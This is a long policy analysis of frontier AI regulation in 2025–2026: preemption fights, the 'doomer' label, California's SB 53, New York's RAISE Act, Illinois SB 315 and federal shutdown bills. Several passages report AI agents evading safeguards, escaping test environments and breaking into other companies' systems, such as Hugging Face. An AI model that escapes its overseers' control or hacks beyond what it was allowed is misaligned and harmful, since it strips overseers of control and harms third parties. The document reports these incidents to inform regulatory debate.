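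A ban is harder to enforce than a permit system because a single successful cheat could defeat it. Ball and Tegmark's debate covered the risks of a ban by one country alone, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped by itself, China's best company would catch up in around six months, so they wanted both governments in charge. But they admitted that clusters of fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult to find, and their limit was 16. They proposed combining sales records, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This might catch most violators, but inspectors would need to catch nearly all of them. A hidden cluster of 50 chips would still take about eight months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give inspectors some time unless someone discovered a much more efficient method.

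The institutions behind a ban would also give a few people a lot of power. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions, and other countries would have to accept limits they could not vote on. Scher and colleagues replied that the present course was worse, because it could leave one to ten people at a private company in control of a superintelligence. That comparison assumes the company could control it, which they think is unlikely. If they're right that nobody could, the company's leaders would gain no lasting power, and the case for the agreement would rest on preventing extinction rather than tyranny.

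Ending the ban could concentrate power further. Scher and colleagues suggest a single AI project under global monitoring as one condition for lifting the restrictions. A reader of ControlAI's plan saw a similar project in it, a version of the Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. The people running such a project would be the only ones allowed to build the world's most powerful technology, and neither proposal had worked out how everyone else could remove them.

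## The "doomer" label in the campaign to preempt state AI laws, 2025 to early 2026

While ControlAI and MIRI were drafting plans to stop the development of superintelligence, Republicans in Congress and the White House were trying to use federal law to override state regulation of AI, which is known as preemption. Some of the campaign's leaders called their opponents "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause human extinction.

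### Four attempts in ten months

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without Democratic votes. But everything in such a bill has to concern money, so the Senate version, which Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz of Texas championed, tied the moratorium to new federal funds for broadband. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, supporters also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and exempted laws that don't single out AI.

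The moratorium divided Republicans. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned about "50 different states hyper-regulating AI", while Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she couldn't "imagine destroying federalism", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. In late June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered a five-year version that would spare some laws protecting children and artists. The consumer group Public Citizen replied in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new language "fixes nothing". Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost, so the count overstates how many senators opposed preemption in principle.

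In September, Cruz said a moratorium on state AI laws was "not at all dead" (Whitford, 2025, *State AI law moratorium proposal 'not at all dead'*). On November 20, Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but that attempt also failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 11. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump relied on lawsuits, federal funding and federal agencies. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with listed laws could lose some of their broadband funds. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI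 models that would override conflicting state rules.

Finally, he asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft could not preempt state laws on child safety, data centers or the government's own use of AI. These exemptions did not apply to the task force, which could sue over any state AI law it considered unlawful. Governor Newsom responded that Trump and his AI adviser David Sacks were "running a con", according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*.

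The White House published the resulting framework on March 20, 2026. Five of its seven parts asked Congress for new federal action on subjects such as fraud and child safety, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026). But on frontier model development, the administration wanted to remove the states' rules and asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body" to replace them. It also asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when other people used their models unlawfully, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI*. Neil Chilson, who had attacked the RAAIA two years earlier, called the framework "serious" and urged Congress to act.

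### The claim that the danger is imaginary

Cruz had mocked warnings about AI before the moratorium was proposed. In September 2023 he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" and accused colleagues of embracing "doomsday AI scenarios as justification for expanded federal regulation". He gave "licensing regimes" and a new agency to police computer code as examples of extremely onerous proposals (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*). Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had announced their licensing framework that month. At a committee meeting in July 2024, Cruz said "these existential dangers are all theoretical", because nobody had ever seen such damage from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*).

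In August 2025, Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency that year, argued that the "doomer" story had turned out wrong (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). The story predicted that one AI would improve itself and leave all the others behind, but he said the leading companies' models had stayed close together.

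Cruz was right that AI had not caused a catastrophe, but that doesn't answer people who want precautions because the first one might be irreversible. In the same 2024 speech, he also named cybersecurity as a risk that Congress could guard against immediately. Sacks rebutted only one scenario, and his rebuttal doesn't rule out misuse. If five companies have equally capable models, a terrorist who wants help with a weapon can try all five.

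### The claim that a funded network is behind the state bills

On October 14, 2025, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

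The following month he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had spent $1 billion. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with AI catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt found that much of their money came from a few donors with ties to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn. She concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots.

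Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had combined the two accusations in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He likened believers in AI catastrophe to a cult and argued that companies wanting protection from competitors would exploit the believers' sincerity.

A small group of donors did pay for much of the AI safety movement, and some of them had a stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some of the money is also hard to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that undisclosed donors other than Anthropic gave at least $5.5 million of the money that one safety group passed on for election spending.

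But the $1 billion covered all work to study or reduce the risk, including technical research, and only a small part went to lobbying. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and saw huge benefits in AI as well as unprecedented risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that most people's main worries were cheating, bias and losing their jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about." In April 2026, when advocacy groups urged Democrats to refuse the industry's campaign money, they too cited rising costs, jobs, deepfakes and harm to children, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

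Sacks cited an international survey as evidence that the donors had changed public opinion. In China, 83 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The comparison can't show that American donors caused the difference. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reports the same two figures, along with 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands, neither of which was the main target of American lobbying.

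He also exaggerated Anthropic's role in the state laws. The company had asked Wiener to cut much of SB 1047 and gave the amended bill only tentative support, though it endorsed later California legislation. Trump's final order mentions only one state law by name, Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by AI systems, not extinction.

### The claim that the real aim is to stop AI

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but can't give them money or coordinate with them. Fortune (2025) reported that the group's leaders warned of a "vast force" working to slow AI down. One of its stated goals was to counter "doomer" calls about AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

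Conservatives who wanted strict regulation faced an accusation similar to the one against effective altruists. In September 2025 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said their manifesto hinted at "sweeping government interventions" to "decelerate the pace of change" (Lexington Institute, *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement*).

Some safety advocates openly wanted to stop the most advanced AI, as MIRI's draft agreement shows. It was harder to say this of the legislators behind the state bills, who were asking companies for safety plans and incident reports. Opponents got better evidence later in 2026, when the legislators behind the three strongest state laws on frontier AI, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on companies to make a verified agreement to "pace" development until safety research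 caught up (California State Senate, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

The sponsors of the mild laws did come to favor a slowdown, but they were asking companies to agree to one. They did so after reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The sponsors may have planned this all along without saying so, or the news may have changed their minds.

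### What the campaign cited as proof

The Center for AI Policy's drafts were not central to this campaign, since none of its leaders' statements above quotes them. Cruz's remark about licensing regimes comes closest, but he made it seven months before the group announced the RAAIA. Thierer's (2025) *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, submitted to a House working group, and Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* both used SB 1047 as their warning about frontier AI laws. Someone may well have brought up a model bill in a podcast or a private briefing.

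One reason is that SB 1047 made a better example than the drafts, since a legislature had passed it. The RAAIA was also a federal bill, so a ban on state AI laws would not have prevented it. People who wanted Congress to set a single national rule had little reason to point out that it might be a permit system.

The campaign's formal documents relied mostly on other arguments:

| Text | Patchwork of state laws | Race with China or other rivals | Censorship or bias | Motives of safety advocates |
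|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer's comments, April 2025 | Main argument | Yes | Briefly | No |
| Cruz's speech on his AI framework, September 2025 | Yes | Main argument | Yes | No |
| Leaked draft of Trump's order, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final order, December 2025 | Yes | Yes, without naming China | Yes | No |

Cruz's 2025 speech was very different from his earlier ones. He called AI a race with China and proposed letting companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules. He did not mention doomsday or regulatory capture (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*).

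The language of Trump's order also softened between the draft and the signing. The draft blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", Tech Policy Press reported, nearly repeating what Sacks had said about Anthropic a month earlier. It also attacked California's SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" about catastrophic risk. Both passages were gone by December, but the final order still threatened laws like SB 53, because it told the Commerce Department to look for state disclosure rules that might violate the First Amendment.

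The censorship argument was mainly about discrimination laws. According to MeriTalk, Sacks said that states were encouraging "woke AI" and might force developers to build diversity requirements into their models. In the order, Trump wrote that Colorado's law might make AI give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. That complaint is about left-wing politics and doesn't depend on whether anyone worries about extinction.

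### The case for a single national rule

Thierer made the best case for preemption without speculating about his opponents' motives. Legislators around the country introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Many of the bills defined basic terms differently, including "artificial intelligence." Unlike large companies, startups can't hire lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules. Because developers sell the same model everywhere, a strict law in California also affects users in Texas, who had no vote on it.

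Thierer proposed a "learning period", a temporary ban on new state and federal AI rules while officials found out which problems were real. Congress had imposed similar limits before, blocking special state taxes on internet access in 1998 and limiting federal regulation of private human spaceflight in 2004. Existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unsafe products would still have applied to AI. Thierer could also cite a Democrat, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who signed his state's AI law in 2024 but warned that a patchwork of state laws would deter competition and asked Congress for a national approach.

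LawAI, a legal research group, agreed that frontier AI was largely a matter for the federal government and that a bad early law could be hard to undo. But it pointed out that most of the 900 bills would never pass and that the state laws in force did not yet burden developers much. The moratorium was also far broader than its precedents. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it blocked state laws on fares, routes and services but left states in charge of matters such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. The AI moratorium would have removed almost all state laws aimed at the technology without replacing them.

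LawAI compared this to deciding in the 1880s, soon after electricity reached American homes, which level of government should regulate it for the next ten years. Nobody then could have known that long-distance power lines would make electricity an interstate business. LawAI recommended that Congress first adopt federal rules on a subject and then preempt state laws on it.

The patchwork argument was weaker for frontier AI than for other subjects. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three centered on published safety plans. The bills covered only developers with very large training runs or budgets, so they affected few startups. Some of their differences were also easy to reconcile. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a company that always reports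 within 72 hours meets both requirements. Conflicting definitions of discrimination are much harder to reconcile.

Many Republican state officials rejected preemption for their own reasons, and they are hard to describe as part of a network of effective altruists. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress in June 2025 to drop the moratorium because it would take away their power to protect their residents. Sarah Lightner, who introduced the Michigan bill, is also a Republican. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to abandon his AI transparency bill in early 2026. He responded by campaigning against "tech oligarch" money, and in June he won his race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

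Sacks made some concessions to such critics. He wrote that the administration's plan was not an "AI amnesty" or an "AI moratorium", and that it would not touch state child safety laws or force communities to accept data centers (Ben's Bites, *David Sacks says AI preemption won't apply to state laws*).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI transparency bill. The PAC's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

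Their first advertisement made much the same argument, warning of "Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and a "chaotic patchwork". It also said Bores was supported by "groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" (Slashdot, *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*). Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed in 2022, three years before Bores ran for Congress, so the ad was presumably referring to old donations to those groups. Later ads attacked Bores over a subject unrelated to AI safety, his past work at the data company Palantir. The super PAC did use the label elsewhere, tying Public First, a rival group that supports safety rules, to "doomerism", according to The Verge Today.

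Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Groups on that side then spent far more on Bores than Leading the Future spent against him:

| | Amount or share |
|---|---|
| Spending for Bores by AI safety super PACs | $19.26 million |
| Spending against him by Leading the Future | $8.15 million |
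| Vote for Micah Lasher, the winner | 39.1 percent |
| Vote for Bores | 35 percent |

These figures come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, but the result was hardly a victory for Leading the Future's policies, because the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted to halt new data centers. On election night he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

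Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the attack had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be partly true, but Bores also got $19 million of outside help, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher started as the favorite and had $10 million in backing from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. With so much happening at once, one race isn't enough to tell what effect any of the spending had.

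### Money and opinion beyond Manhattan

Rogelberg reported that by late June 2026, AI safety super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on that year's elections, while groups like Leading the Future had spent $22 million. Around 70 percent of the safety side's spending had therefore gone to one losing candidate. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after passing $20 million to allied groups (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

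In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue. Neither result measures support for preemption, because someone who fears AI may still want the federal government to write the rules.

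Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these committees spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who regulated AI without the industry's agreement would face expensive attacks. In May 2026 it also endorsed three Democrats who had said that AI needed rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). After Bores lost, Vlasto said the group would keep supporting candidates who favored a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", and did not mention "doomers".

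## State laws after the veto: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

While Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on frontier models. All three require less of developers than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. None requires a permit, lets an official shut a model down or creates a new crime. By November 2026, though, Newsom was recommending an emergency shutdown power that went further than the bill he had vetoed.

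### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). It applies to developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

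The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

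Each company writes its own plan. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million if a company skips a test it promised in its plan, but skipping a test it never promised breaks no rule. A company can change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is no more than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to about $14 million for a first violation involving the training run in the earlier example.

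Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into another company's network and does $40 million of damage without hurting anyone. The damage is far below the $1 billion threshold, so the developer would have to report it only if the model also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

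### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. It covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on training, and it banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a disaster. On June 3, before the final vote, *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (Frazier, 2025) described a yearly audit requirement, but Phillips-Robins and Singer found none when they examined the bill in July. The sponsors, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, probably removed it in between.

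Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in 2026. The final version follows California's law closely. It has no ban on risky releases, and its maximum fines are a tenth of those in the earlier version. New York kept its shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to register with the state. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that registration opened in November 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

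Illinois adopted the same basic template in SB 315 and added yearly audits by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (anintent, 2026, citing NBC News), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

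The auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass every year. Audits are still useful, because without them a state has to rely on whistleblowers, reporters or luck to discover that a company has broken its promises.

| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
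|---|---|---|---|---|
| License to train or release | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Passed in June 2025, then removed | No |
| Duty to be able to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
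| Maximum civil fine | 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million (originally $10 million, then $30 million) | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New crimes | None after the August 2024 amendments | None | None | None |

### Why the drafters dropped the stronger parts

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and the following month Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its advice. Until then, SB 53 had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

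The experts argued for starting with transparency because there was little evidence about which precautions worked, and published plans and incident reports would provide some. Anthropic had made a similar argument about SB 1047. Jackson (2025) writes in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that the experts' report did not mention a kill switch. A change of view about what works could therefore explain why SB 53 has no shutdown duty.

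CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill required yearly audits from 2030 and let the attorney general update the definition of covered models. Wiener removed both provisions before the final vote. The experts' advice can't explain the removal of the audits, because they wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent checks on what companies said. In September, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) attributed recent changes to the bill to "opposition concerns". The registered opponents were almost all business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, so lobbying is the best explanation for the removal of the audits.

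There is less evidence that Wiener was afraid of looking extreme. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the shift toward transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, but the disputes they describe were about liability, shutdown, surveillance of cloud customers and the compute threshold, not anyone's motives. In his statement in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), Wiener presents the bill as carrying out the experts' recommendations.

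The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which opponents had tied to effective altruist donors, sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53. That fits the theory that legislators dropped provisions to avoid the "doomer" label. However, the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute are both on SB 53's public list of supporters, alongside the California Democratic Party and the state's labor federation. A legislator who dropped a provision to avoid the label would be unlikely to say so, and there may be more to this explanation than the public record shows.

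Wiener also needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 was much harder to veto because it was based on the advice of Newsom's own experts. It also passed more easily, with seven votes against it in the Assembly compared with 16 against SB 1047.

In New York, Bores and Gounardes got the ban on risky releases through the legislature but lost it in negotiations with Hochul, so the sponsors are unlikely to have changed their minds about it. The super PAC Leading the Future had begun its campaign against Bores a month before Hochul signed the bill, which may have strengthened the companies' bargaining position. But matching California's law also addressed the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of laws, and Hochul could have wanted that without pressure from lobbyists.

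### Too much regulation or too little

Frazier, a law professor, thought the original RAISE Act would fail to meet its own goals. A $10 million fine is a small expense for a giant company but could ruin a smaller one, and he expected an understaffed attorney general to sue the smaller companies because they would have weaker legal teams. Nobody could say in advance which releases posed an "unreasonable" risk, so he thought companies would protect themselves by writing ever longer reports, and judges with little knowledge of AI would have to decide.

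He objected to audits partly because he thought a mild law would become stricter. As courts interpreted the act, he argued, audits would become more demanding and more expensive without any new vote in the legislature. If several states had similar laws and their courts read them differently, a company might need a separate auditor for each state.

Salib replied that most of these objections apply to any law, since all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators are short of staff. He said very few startups spend $100 million on training. He also predicted that other states would find it easier to copy a well-drafted law than to invent an incompatible one. Illinois did this a year later, but it used California's law and the amended RAISE Act as models rather than the version Salib was defending.

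The final New York law met some of Frazier's objections by dropping the ban on unreasonable risks, but its smaller fines strengthen his point about large companies. The patchwork complaint also persisted. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still described an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the three laws "essentially a national framework". Crowell's description is more accurate for frontier developers because the laws share most of their definitions and thresholds.

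Many safety groups supported SB 53 but thought it was too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed making it the national standard, argued that a company could comply with a plan that amounted to doing "essentially nothing". If a company found that a model already on the market posed a catastrophic risk, the law would not require it to reduce that risk. The group also complained that nobody had to verify what companies said and that officials had no emergency powers. Newsom conceded in 2025 that the law "does a little, not enough".

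The group was arguing against a weak federal law that might replace stronger state ones, so it had a reason to stress SB 53's gaps. It was right about most of them, but it omitted that a company must publicly justify any material change to its plan. Abandoning a promise would therefore at least attract attention.

### California's plans to tighten the rules

In September 2026 Newsom also signed SB 813, which lets the state certify independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to study much stronger measures and report by November 16. The measures in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) include placing independent verifiers inside the large labs, checking the safety plans that SB 53 requires, and making developers build a kill switch. The order also called for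 a broader definition of reportable incidents that would cover recent cases of AI agents escaping control.

The order cited those cases as a reason to act. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown. Kuang attributed Newsom's "change of tune" on the kill switch to growing public alarm.

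The agencies went further than the order. Their report, which Newsom released on November 18, recommended that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training as well as before release. It also recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Even the early versions of SB 1047 left compulsory shutdowns to a court, so this power is closer to the RAAIA's.

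The report also recommended a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), a policy director at LawAI praised the report and described the proposed limit as a ban. But the report recommended holding the power in reserve rather than imposing a cap immediately. A campaign called AI Special Session objects that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late.

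These are still recommendations. On December 1 Newsom said he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare for laws he expected to pass within months (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to "pace" AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney wants mandatory safety evaluations. The decision will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January and has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

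### Did one law lead to the next?

The laws did not grow steadily stricter. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, and the RAISE Act became weaker between its passage and its final form. California's enactment of SB 53 seems to have weakened the New York bill, because it gave Hochul a milder, ready-made alternative. Under the foot-in-the-door argument, a modest law should instead make a drastic one more likely.

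After SB 53, however, states added requirements. New York added registration, a faster reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois added audits, and California may now add shutdown orders. Opponents who expected more demands after SB 53 were right, and the possibility was written into the law. Its findings say that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller developers' models become dangerous, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, urged Newsom and the legislature to enact the November recommendations.

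SB 53 made the later steps easier, which is one of the mechanisms Volokh described, though a sequence of increasingly strict laws doesn't prove that each caused the next. Illinois could borrow SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer and add an audit clause. In California, an official can order an auditor to verify a safety plan only if companies already have to write one.

But most of the stricter ideas were older than the laws that supposedly led to them. Audits and the kill switch were in SB 1047, and both survived its defeat. McNerney introduced SB 813 in early 2025, months before SB 53 passed. By February 2026 someone had also proposed a ballot measure to create an AI safety commission, which companies would have to notify before expanding a system's capabilities (Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026)).

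The escapes and hacking explain the timing of California's latest plans much better than SB 53 does. Newsom already thought the law was too weak, but he did not order work on a kill switch until September 2026. SB 53 may have influenced the form of his response, since the incidents exposed a gap in its reporting rules that legislators could fill by amending a definition. Without SB 53, California might have responded more slowly, or gone back to SB 1047 and passed something harsher.

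Congress is a rough comparison. Its members were also considering emergency shutdown powers in 2026, even though it had enacted no frontier safety law, not even a modest one, to build on.

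## Shutdown powers and a criminal ban reach Congress, 2026

Between July and September 2026, members of Congress introduced three bills that together contain all the disputed powers in the RAAIA: permits for advanced AI, emergency shutdowns and prison terms. Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored two of them. The third, from two leading progressives, would permanently ban superintelligence and imprison violators for up to 20 years.

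### What the summer's incidents changed

In June, the federal government used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, showing that officials would restrict a frontier model under a law written for other purposes. That month, Anthropic's most powerful model broke into nearly all of an agency's classified systems within hours during an authorized security test, according to the 5 Calls campaign page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*.

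On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Two days after the disclosure, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act.

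The text of the first bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, carries a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's admission and about a day before Hugging Face reported the attack. A press account on Lieu's website says that he and his Republican partner acted "in light of" the admission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026)). But the breach can explain only why the bill got so much attention, since Lieu's office had already drafted it. The June events are a more plausible cause, and the sponsors also cited an incident from that month.

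The FRONTIER Act is older still, having developed out of the Great American AI Act, whose discussion draft is dated June 2 (U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026)). The 269-page draft came out days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The incidents had a clearer effect on the third bill. Common Dreams described it as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which acknowledged that their programs had escaped human control. The main argument of its Senate sponsor, Bernie Sanders of Vermont, was that it was irresponsible to let the companies build something more advanced if their leaders admitted they were losing control. He had already been calling for a pause, so the incidents probably hardened his position more than they created it.

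By September, some AI industry leaders were urging Congress to act. President Trump resisted more government oversight, which put him at odds with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House in 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to slow, restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. It would not require permits or create any crimes.

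The bill covers companies that sell access to an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices, if they made at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. At the price and chip speed from the earlier examples, $2 an hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the first test works out to:

(10⁸ ÷ 2) × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

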